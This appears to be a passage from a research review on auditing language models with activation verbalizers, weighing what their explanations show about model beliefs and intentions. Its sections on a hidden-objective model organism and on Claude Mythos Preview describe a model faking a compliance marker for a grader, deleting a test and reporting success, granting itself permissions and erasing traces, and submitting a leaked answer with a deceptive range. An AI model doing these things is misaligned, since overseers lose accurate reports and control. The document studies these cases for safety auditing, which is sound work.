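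Two further findings may help explain why NLAs do badly on these questions. When Im and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its output probabilities, it closed only 20.4% of the gap for DeepSeek and made Gemma's predictions worse than no edit. Closeness between activations, which NLA training rewards, is therefore a poor guide to behaviour in this setting. They also found that the suggestion's influence passed largely through the words of the question and through filler such as line breaks and indentation, and confirmed this by swapping activations at those tokens between the two original runs. An auditor who reads only the tokens where the model discusses the dilemma could miss much of that influence.

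Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the causal link is missing from activations or whether current tools fail to report it. Training two copies of a verbalizer on CHIVE's outcomes would help to decide. Both would start from the same weights and train on the same examples, but one would receive the target model's activations and the other only the transcript. Because both would start with much of the target's knowledge, a fair test would also need a target whose weights had changed since the copies were made. If the copy with activations still predicted outcomes no better than the other, the causal link would probably be missing from the activations it read.

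## Testing claims about intentions and goals

The intention claim is that Claude Mythos Preview added the variable "No_macro_used" to mislead the grader. Even if the model expected a grader and added the variable only to graded work, it might have done so out of habit.

If a model does something for a purpose rather than out of habit, it must have the purpose before it acts. The act should also depend on its expected effect, so the model should drop the act if the effect is certain to happen anyway, and look for another way to produce the effect if the act can't.

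### A definition that behaviour can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. The definition excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have reason to burn the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway.

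In the formal version, $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ is another policy it could have followed, and $U$ is its total utility. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if some $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y=Y_\pi}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from the alternative when the outcomes $Y$ stay as they would have been under $\pi$. To exclude side effects, the definition requires that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy the inequality. It uses a set because agents often act for several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but keep her money if giving achieved only one of these.

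Both expectations depend on what the agent believes about the world. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An intention claim about a language model therefore fails if the belief claim it relies on fails.

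Nobody can look up a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. This version agrees with the utility-based one if the agent does as well as possible under every such change and departs from its default behaviour only when doing so increases its utility. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is close enough to such an agent for the test to be useful, but leave open how far this holds for language models. A change in behaviour is therefore evidence of an intention, but not proof.

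In one experiment, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user brought up bananas first, but kept hinting when the user brought up apples. The apple run is an important control because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any mention of fruit.

Another example gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. This is wrong if GPT-4 did not recognize what the text was about until the added sentence named it. But GPT-4 may have recognized the subject from the start, and the sentence may have led it to put avoiding harm above being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional. Under either reading, the added sentence was meant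 only to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also changed something else.

### Timing, substitution and persistence

An auditor can derive three tests from this definition. The table applies them to the "No_macro_used" variable and shows the result each account predicts.

| Test | What the auditor does | If the variable is there to mislead a grader | If adding such variables is a habit |
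|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Read activations before the model starts writing the variable | Explanations already connect a false marker with a grader | The connection appears only once the variable is in the text, or never |
| Substitution, outcome secured | State that the grader has already recorded the rule as met | The variable disappears | The variable stays |
| Substitution, means blocked | State that the grader deletes unused variables before reading | The variable disappears, perhaps replaced by a false comment | The variable stays |
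| Persistence | Set tasks with other rules and other ways to signal compliance | False signals appear wherever a grader would see them | False signals appear only in familiar forms |

The substitution tests mention a grader in the prompt, which could change the model's behaviour by itself. They need a control like the apple, such as a prompt that mentions the grader just as prominently but states that the grader ignores file names.

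Timing is the easiest test because it uses an existing run, but it is also the weakest, since a model can represent a purpose in advance and then act for some other reason. The absence of an early reading is even weaker evidence, because an NLA can omit things.

A lasting goal differs from the purpose of a single act because it persists. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level. The agent appeared to be going after the coin, but when researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been aiming for the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did adapt to the coin's new position. Tests on levels like those in the first agent's training could not have distinguished the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

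### The reward-bias auditing game

The most thorough test of whether NLAs can uncover a motive uses the model organism built on Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits its reward model's flaws. The model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper that lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they tell users to see a doctor. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

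*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* introduced the organism and found that it does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, including things that training never reinforced. The organism therefore passed a persistence test without anyone reading its activations. Separate habits would have been much less likely to extend to new biases. Four teams then audited the organism without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

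Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same job to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. The agent could talk to the organism, and in different runs it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. It ended each run by writing a report on the root cause of the organism's odd behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned until it matched their verdicts on 22 reports.

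| Training data the agent could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% of runs succeed with an NLA, and under 3% without one |
| Pretraining data only, including the documents about the invented paper | Search alone does well, and the NLA adds nothing |
| All training data | The NLA raises the success rate |

The percentages come from Anthropic's announcement of the method, in which Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and urges caution. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The agent did worse with all the training data than with the pretraining data alone, apparently because it assumed the cause was in the later stages of training and searched there.

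Without training data, even the agents with an NLA failed more than five times out of six. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.15)^{10} \approx 0.80$$

at the higher rate, and 0.72 at the lower one. But the auditor would then have ten reports, of which one or two were probably right, and no answer key to pick them out. The rate is more useful when a follow-up test can separate the right reports from the wrong ones.

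The result also depends on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the usual depth for Anthropic's NLAs, often mentioned particular biases but never the reward model behind them. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know in advance which layer to read, and an auditor using the usual depth here would have found the biases but missed the motive behind them.

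In a typical successful run, the agent got the organism to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as a known reward-model bias. Mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that opens the assistant's reply. This timing favours reading them as signs of an intention, because the organism had not yet written anything. However, they also appeared on generic prompts that gave the organism no bias to exploit. They could reflect a standing goal or a topic that training had made prominent in every conversation.

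The verbalizer began as a copy of the organism, so it may also have supplied the Oxford paper from its own weights. That would seriously weaken the evidence that the motive was active in one particular reply, but it would hardly matter to an auditor who wants to know what training put into the model, because the organism has the same knowledge. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help settle where the content came from. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, the mentions would not depend on the organism's activations.

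The rubric requires less evidence than an intention claim does. A report succeeds if it establishes that the organism knows of its biases as a documented phenomenon, which is a belief claim. The further claim, that the organism adds chocolate to please a reward model, rests on how its makers trained it and on the biases that training did not reinforce. A substitution test would address this claim directly by telling the organism that reward models have been corrected and now penalize chocolate, then checking whether it leaves the chocolate out.

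### Misaligned finetunes

A related test of activation oracles was less informative. Karvonen and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on three kinds of bad advice (risky investments, dangerous stunts in extreme sports, and harmful medical advice), producing six models. Training on such narrow data sometimes makes a model broadly misaligned, so that it recommends self-harm or expresses a wish to take over the world.

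The researchers ran each finetuned model and its original on the same prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They gave the difference to the oracle and asked it only to describe what was happening in the text. The prompts were innocuous, so anything the oracle reported about finance or medicine probably came from the finetuning. An auditing agent then used the oracle's answer to form a hypothesis about what the finetuning had changed.

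The average grade was 2 out of 5, which corresponds to identifying the subject of the bad advice. A higher grade required the agent to notice that the model was misaligned, or at least that something was wrong with it. An earlier technique that also works on activation differences got the same average, but its users had to tune its settings over about 100 trial runs, while the oracle needed no tuning. Methods that don't use the model's internals did slightly worse than both.

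The oracle's grade may be low because five of the six models had nothing to find beyond the subject of their training. Half of the finetuning data was ordinary chat, which mostly prevented general misalignment, and only the Qwen model trained on risky investments showed any. The experiment therefore shows that an oracle can identify what a model's training was about, but it can't show whether the oracle would distinguish a model with the goal of making its users lose money from one that has learned a reckless style of financial advice.

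### Motives that nobody wrote down

In the auditing game, the motive was written down in English before the model acquired it. The invented paper named the biases, described them and explained that reward models share them. An NLA that reports "known reward model biases" has recovered a description that someone planted. This is still a real success, because the NLA's own training data did not include the paper. A goal that arises from reward alone would have no such description. The model might represent it only as a tendency to favour certain actions, and a verbalizer would then have to describe something the model never read about.

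Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a version of this worry. A model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it, and they are unsure whether an NLA would find such information. The misaligned finetunes are somewhat closer to the unplanted case, because their training data consisted of bad advice with no explanation of why anyone would give it. For these finetunes, the oracle recovered the subject.

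A better comparison would use two organisms with the same goal. One would learn it from documents describing it, and the other only from rewards for acting on it. A persistence test would confirm that both had acquired the goal. If NLAs succeeded on the first organism and failed on the second, the current win rates would be weak evidence that NLAs can detect goals nobody planted. Even the second organism would be simpler than a production model, whose training changes its behaviour in many ways at once.

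### Grader reasoning and cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview applies a verbalizer to behaviour that nobody planted. The cases come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic has not observed the cover-ups in the final version.

The task in the "No_macro_used" case ruled out macros, Python and scripts. Explanations of the variable's own tokens include the phrases "compliance marker" and "possibly to cheat detection". Another describes the variable as signalling that the script avoids certain tools, which a reader could learn from its name. The explanations also include speculation about what the grader checks, although the model wrote nothing about grading. This speculation is the strongest part of the evidence because a reader could not get it from the variable's name.

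These readings come from the variable itself, so they don't establish that the purpose came before it. Anthropic also did not test whether the awareness of a grader affected the output. A person who saw a script full of macros with a statement that it used none would suspect an attempt to fool a checker, even without seeing the activations. The published evidence is compatible with both columns of the table above.

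A second training episode allows a rough comparison of explanations before and after the model broke a rule. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. While it was still weighing the deletion, the explanations included the phrase "grading prioritizes the new file". Afterwards, they described worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The explanations therefore referred to grading before the deletion, but referred most clearly to getting caught after it. The system prompt had mentioned a reward for passing tests, which could account for the early reference to grading. Sparse autoencoder features indicated that the model was aware of breaking a rule, but none concerned a grader. Anthropic trusts the explanations here because those for about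 10% of the tokens pointed to a grader, and it suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for one.

In another episode, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using a workaround that removed its own traces after running. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The explanations described the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for strategic manipulation were active while it happened. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was already active when the model wrote the line that triggered the workaround, so the timing evidence for concealment is stronger here than in the episode with the variable.

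The comment and the explanation attribute the same act to different purposes, so the episode suits a substitution test. Researchers could restart the model just before the cleanup under two conditions. In one, file comparisons ignore the affected file, so tidiness gives no reason to clean up. In the other, a permanent log has already recorded every change, so cleaning up can't hide anything. If the purpose is tidiness, the model should stop cleaning up in the first condition, and if it is avoiding detection, the model should stop in the second. If the model cleans up in both, it might have both purposes, or just a habit of removing temporary changes.

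The system card also describes a run that appears to include both an accident and a deception. The model was not allowed to read certain database records that held the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked number and chose an uncertainty range that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". An auditor should judge the search and the choice of range separately, because only the second appears to have been deceptive. However, the model gave its reason for the range in its written reasoning, so the explanations mostly confirm what the transcript shows.

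### Signs of wrongdoing are not yet a motive

A model can represent an action as wrong without taking it because it is wrong or intending to hide it. Anthropic has evidence on this from steering Mythos Preview in a session where it searched for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Weakening the feature led the model to do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also stopped the search, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused.

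If the feature had represented the model's goal, strengthening it should have produced more searching. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its bad associations. In some other settings, moderate strengthening did increase the misbehaviour before refusals predominated. An explanation that mentions risk or rule-breaking may therefore describe something that makes the model less likely to misbehave.

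Features and natural-language explanations can suggest different motives for the same action, as they did for a permissions bypass that, according to Anthropic's researchers, the model saw as legitimate. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then left a placeholder for the setting and wrote a comment telling the user to add it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote this plan. But the explanations from the moment of the first block described leaving the choice to the user as the right decision.

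Anthropic regards the two as compatible, since the features may track getting around a check without any sense that this is wrong. The model's behaviour supports part of that view. After the first block, it tried another way to do the same thing, which by Ward and colleagues' test suggests that it was aiming to make the setting available. But a comment told the user about the setting, which is evidence against an intention to keep it secret from the user. After a second block, the model wrote a clean script.

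### When talk of deception appears

The timing test gives a clearer result for the rigged tool in the Opus 4.6 audit. The NLA explanations mentioned deception only when the model reported its own answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492. This is evidence against a plan to deceive, although the NLA could have missed an earlier plan.

According to the system prompt, the user could not see the tool's output, but the model had to report results accurately. Researchers could test the concealment claim further by making the output visible to the user and changing nothing else. If the model still wrote 491 without comment, it could hardly be trying to hide the 492 from a user who could see it. If it began to explain the difference, concealment would become more plausible, but a model might also explain the difference because the user is likely to ask about it.

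Bazzani and Mossing tested for silent fabrication using 62 impossible clerical tasks, and read activations at a similar point. For each value that Qwen3-8B invented, they averaged the activations in a window around the end of the value, sampled 48 explanations and had Claude Opus 4.8 rate how clearly each one indicated a fabrication. Only about 1% of explanations passed the threshold on transcripts without fabrication, so a pass is good evidence that the value was invented. The pass rate varies so much between training runs of the same kind of NLA that Bazzani and Mossing don't use the test to compare NLAs.

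Explanations mentioned the invention about equally often for activations throughout the invented text. The signal therefore didn't appear only at the end, where the model could have recognized the finished value as false. It weakened when the window extended beyond the invented text, which suggests that the neighbouring tokens carry less of it. The test doesn't separate tokens before the invention from those after it, so it can't show whether Qwen had decided to invent a value before starting to write it.

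A low rate of false alarms also doesn't show that the signal concerns dishonesty. Bazzani and Mossing compare fabricated values with real ones, but an auditor also needs transcripts in which a user openly asks Qwen for made-up records. If the explanations of those transcripts passed the test just as often, the test would detect invented content whether or not the model was presenting it as real. To find out why Qwen invented the values, researchers could add an option to report a broken tool and state that this also counts as completing the task. If Qwen then stopped inventing values, it had probably been inventing them to complete the task, and misleading the user would look more like a side effect.

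### Whether hidden motives can be checked

Anthropic's researchers recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works only where it is least needed, on questions about ordinary behaviour, which steering, attribution graphs and training data can settle. Claims about a concealed objective or strategic deception can be checked against ground truth only in a model organism, where somebody planted the objective or deception. A production model has no such ground truth, so the explanation remains an unconfirmed hypothesis. Readers may still take it for a finding because it is fluently written.

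The auditors' best answer is the case of the Russian replies from an early Opus 4.6. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. The NLA's specific and surprising explanation had given them a reason to look, and the training data supplied evidence independent of the NLA.

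This answers the objection that such readings are useless, but only partly answers Šekrst and Geld, because the Russian replies were a malfunction with a recorded cause, and a motive may leave no such record. If a search found that training had rewarded variables like "No_macro_used", that would explain where the behaviour came from, but it would be equally consistent with a habit or an intention.

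Substitution tests compare what the model does when an outcome is open with what it does when the outcome is settled, so they don't need a record of the true motive. Researchers could have run them on the variable, the deleted test file and the cleanup. An independent check is therefore possible for a production model, though Šekrst and Geld are right that these audits did not include one. But a model that suspects the changed situation is staged may behave differently for that reason, and the result would then show only how it behaves in tests.

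Some goals are also much harder to test than others. Researchers can delete a variable before a grader reads it and tell the model they have done so, and the model has little reason to doubt them. But if an explanation suggested that a model was behaving well to avoid retraining, researchers would have to convince it that nobody could ever retrain it, or that retraining was certain whatever it did. A capable model might believe neither, so Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies to goals of that kind.

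## Reporting each claim at the strength its evidence allows

Most people who rely on an audit read only a sentence or two about each finding, without the explanations, controls or failed experiments. They can't tell from a sentence like "the model believed that its user was Russian" whether researchers tested the belief or only read about it in an explanation.

Šekrst and Geld suggest printing the words that identify a state separately from the words that describe what it does, and marking as a hypothesis any description that hasn't passed an intervention test. Karvonen and colleagues advise auditors to separate what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed. A report can do both by using a short form for each claim.

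| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Sentence | One claim with its subject restored, plus the explanation's own words and the token they came from |
| Kind | Prompt, belief, computation, behaviour or intention |
| Transcript alone | What a named reader concludes from the text up to that token |
| Activations add | What the explanation contains beyond that, and whether another tool also found it |
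| Test | The experiment that could have shown the claim to be false, or "none" |
| Result | Counts, including failures and controls |
| Permitted wording | The strongest sentence that the result supports |

It helps to fill in the transcript entry before reading the explanation, because someone who has just read "Russian" will tend to find Russian cues in the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that corroboration has some value too, so a finding can be worth reporting even if the activations add nothing to the transcript.

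### The Russian reply

Anthropic first described this case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a prompt entirely in English, the user writes that it is 3 AM, their mother is asleep in the next room, and they are drinking vodka and feel like dying. An early version of the model replied in Russian.

The researchers read the activations with a verbalizer. The card calls it an activation oracle, but it wrote free descriptions and answered no questions, so it belongs with the NLAs. At "next", the sixth word of the prompt, its explanation included "the text opens with Russian", which is false as a prompt claim. At "sitting", four words later, it described a message "likely translated from Russian". The word "vodka" comes after both. The form for the main belief claim looks like this:

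| Entry | The Russian reply |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The model takes the user to be a native Russian speaker ("likely translated from Russian", at "sitting"). |
| Kind | Belief |
| Transcript alone | No direct cue up to that word, in the researchers' own reading |
| Activations add | Explanations mention Russian from "next" onwards, and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia becomes active at the same word. |
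| Test | None of whether the model accepts this or would revise it |
| Result | None |
| Permitted wording | By the sixth word of the prompt, the model's activations contained information related to Russia. |

The sparse autoencoder feature is important here because the verbalizer, a finetuned early snapshot of Opus 4.6, could have added "Russian" from its own weights. A sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to do that. To test for belief rather than only information, researchers could state early in the prompt that the user grew up in Ohio and speaks only English, then check whether the later readings and the language of the reply change.

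Someone who had only the transcript would probably attribute the Russian reply to the word "vodka". That is a behaviour claim, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it by changing "vodka" to "champagne". The model still replied in Russian, so the reply doesn't require the word "vodka", but they give no rates for the two versions, and the word may still have made a Russian reply more likely. They also present the result as support for the early readings. This support was unnecessary because attention never brings in later text, so the activation at "next" can't depend on the drink, which is named later.

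The researchers found early mentions of the new language in all five transcripts they searched, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, but five is a small sample. Even if only 55% of such transcripts had early mentions, about one in twenty samples of five would have them in every transcript ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). All five transcripts also ended in a switch, so they can't show how often explanations name a foreign language when the model goes on to reply in English. An auditor would need to know that rate to use such explanations as a warning.

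A claim about the model's training fits none of the five kinds, but the same form works for it. The researchers later found malformed training examples, with translated prompts and untranslated replies, which are evidence from outside the NLA. To show that these examples caused the behaviour, someone would have to train the model without them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report doing this.

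| Evidence | Sentence it supports | Sentence that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feature at "next" | The activations contained information related to Russia before the prompt gave a direct cue. | The model believed that the user was Russian. |
| Champagne edit | The model can reply in Russian to this prompt without the word "vodka". | The word "vodka" had no influence. |
| Five transcripts | In five transcripts with a language switch, explanations named the new language well before the model used it. | An explanation that names a foreign language predicts a switch. |
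| Malformed examples | The training data contained examples that could have taught this behaviour. | These examples caused the behaviour. |

Nobody has tested the computation claim that the model replied in Russian *because* it took the user for a Russian speaker, so the table omits it. To test it, researchers could edit "Russian" to "Spanish" in the explanations and steer the model with the difference. A reply in Spanish would be good evidence for the claim, much as the answer "Sacramento" was in the Dallas experiment.

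### Attaching a confidence

A report may also need to state how likely a verbalizer's answer is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of getting this probability from an activation oracle. The comparison used the secret-word guessing game, which has an exact right answer. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model (such as "Hint me") and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles.

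A good confidence figure is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A good figure also *separates* right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

| Method | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
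| Score each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Ask 20 times and take the share of the most common answer | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Take the probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Take the probability of the label "very high" when asked for confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

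Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number doesn't work. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both the right answer and the wrong one, but agreement over twenty samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

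Scoring a list of candidates works best because it removes competition from generic words. When the oracles wrote freely, nearly all their wrong answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". On the same samples, scoring the list found the right word in a third to a half of cases. But an auditor has to know the candidates in advance. The scores add up to 100% across the list, so a wrong candidate can get a high score just because the right one is missing. For the Russian reply, the list would need several languages and an option for no particular language.

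If the auditor has no list, agreement over repeated samples is most reliable, and ten samples are nearly as good as twenty. The calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, and the best setting differs between oracles. Torrielli and colleagues could tune it with only five secret words whose answers they knew. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has neither a list nor known answers, so Torrielli and colleagues suggest using agreement to decide which answers to check first, since it still ranks them fairly well.

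These results cover only a narrow range of claims. A claim about a secret word is closest to a belief claim, because the target model has information from its training that the visible text doesn't contain. The test doesn't show whether the model would revise that information, and it includes no prompt, computation, behaviour or intention claims. All four oracles come from one training recipe, and even within the game, accuracy varied about tenfold between secret words. So if 16 of 20 answers name a grader as the reason for an action, a report should give that count. Converting it to "80% likely" would require a calibration test on intention claims, using model organisms with known goals.

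Šekrst and Geld propose publishing another figure for NLAs, the rate of false claims about the prompt, and treating it as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's processing. Publishing the rate is a good idea, but it isn't necessarily a lower bound, because claims about the prompt could be wrong more often than claims about processing. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are equal. A report can give the false-claim rate for the prompt and add that nobody has measured the error rate for claims like the one at issue.

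### Rewording the question

The report should also include the exact question, because rewording it can change an oracle's scores by up to 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question supplies a motive, so an oracle that answers "yes" makes a claim about intention without having to produce the motive itself. They suspect that their simple training recipe, with one narrow set of questions, increased the oracle's sensitivity to wording.

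Repeated sampling doesn't remove this problem, because all twenty answers respond to the same cue. Torrielli and colleagues found that some wrong answers copied a word from the question. Those answers usually got lower confidence than right ones, but an auditor looking at a single case can't rely on that. It would be safer to spread the twenty samples over four wordings, including one that names no motive and one that suggests the opposite motive, and to report the results for each. The ranking of the five confidence methods was more stable, staying the same in almost every analysis that resampled the secret words, prompts and questions, although there were only three questions.

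An NLA receives no specific question, but a similar choice arises if a judge model later counts how many explanations show something such as awareness of a test. The judge's instructions affect the count, so they should be published with it.

### Wording in published reports

Anthropic's wording about the language-switching case became more certain with retelling. In the system card, the analysis "suggested" that the model had assumed the user's native language was Russian. In the NLA paper, the malformed examples "corroborated" a hypothesis about training. In the public announcement, NLAs helped researchers "discover training data that caused this". The published evidence supports "suggested" and "corroborated" better than "caused".

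Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, because the tools didn't help predictors in their tests and the NLA explanations almost never stated a cause. The same caution applies to the announcement's statement that, on a training task where Claude Mythos Preview cheated, NLAs "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". The paper uses "suggest" instead of "revealed" for what is apparently the same episode, the one with the "No_macro_used" variable. A more exact version would be: "Explanations of the variable mentioned a grader and avoiding detection. No experiment tested whether this influenced the model."

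Šekrst and Geld contrast the careful NLA paper with its announcement, whose title includes the phrase "Claude's thoughts into text", and note that press reports repeated the language of thoughts. They worry that a regulator could treat an explanation as testimony, or the lack of one as exoneration. The worry is reasonable, but the announcement is more cautious than the paper's abstract on one finding. The abstract refers to "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", while the announcement reports that NLAs "suggested" such a belief. The body of the paper claims only that the NLA measure moves in the same direction as the belief should.

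System cards also vary from sentence to sentence in how closely their claims match the evidence. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview discusses a session in which the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. The researchers report that neither features nor explanations provide "clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong", which is useful because it identifies a stronger claim that the evidence didn't support. They then suggest, labeling it as speculation, that the model's "desire to accomplish the user's goals" outweighed its assessment of the risks. But the evidence for a desire consists largely of active features for persisting after failure and trying other methods. A report could state only that those features were active.

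Karvonen and colleagues quote a stronger sentence from a recent system card: "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". The word "knew" implies that the code did conceal misbehaviour and that the model represented this fact. Most readers will also assume that the model represented it before acting, which a reading taken after the cleanup can't support.

Reassuring sentences need the same scrutiny. In the case of the rigged tool, the Opus 4.6 card attributes the answer 491 to an earlier calculation "rather than any intentional deception". The attribution graph supports the claim about the earlier calculation but doesn't rule out an intention to deceive. The card adds that the model afterwards interpreted its behaviour as "misleading and even deceptive". One piece of evidence is that when researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as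 "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This is consistent with the model having registered the discrepancy, but it doesn't show that the model regarded its answer as deceptive. The NLA paper's later wording, that the model was "registering the discrepancy", is closer to what the evidence supports.

A hedge can also be lost when it appears only in a definition. The Mythos Preview card defines "latent evaluation awareness" as cases where tools that read the model's internals *suggest* that it thinks it is in an evaluation. The card later reports that 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits "displayed evaluation awareness", including turns where the model said so openly. Anyone who quotes the percentage without the definition presents a suggestion as a fact about what the model thought. The card does report other details that readers need to judge the figure: another 9.4% of turns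 were ambiguous, only seven of about 2,700 turns in ordinary coding sessions showed latent awareness, and a separate probe agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.
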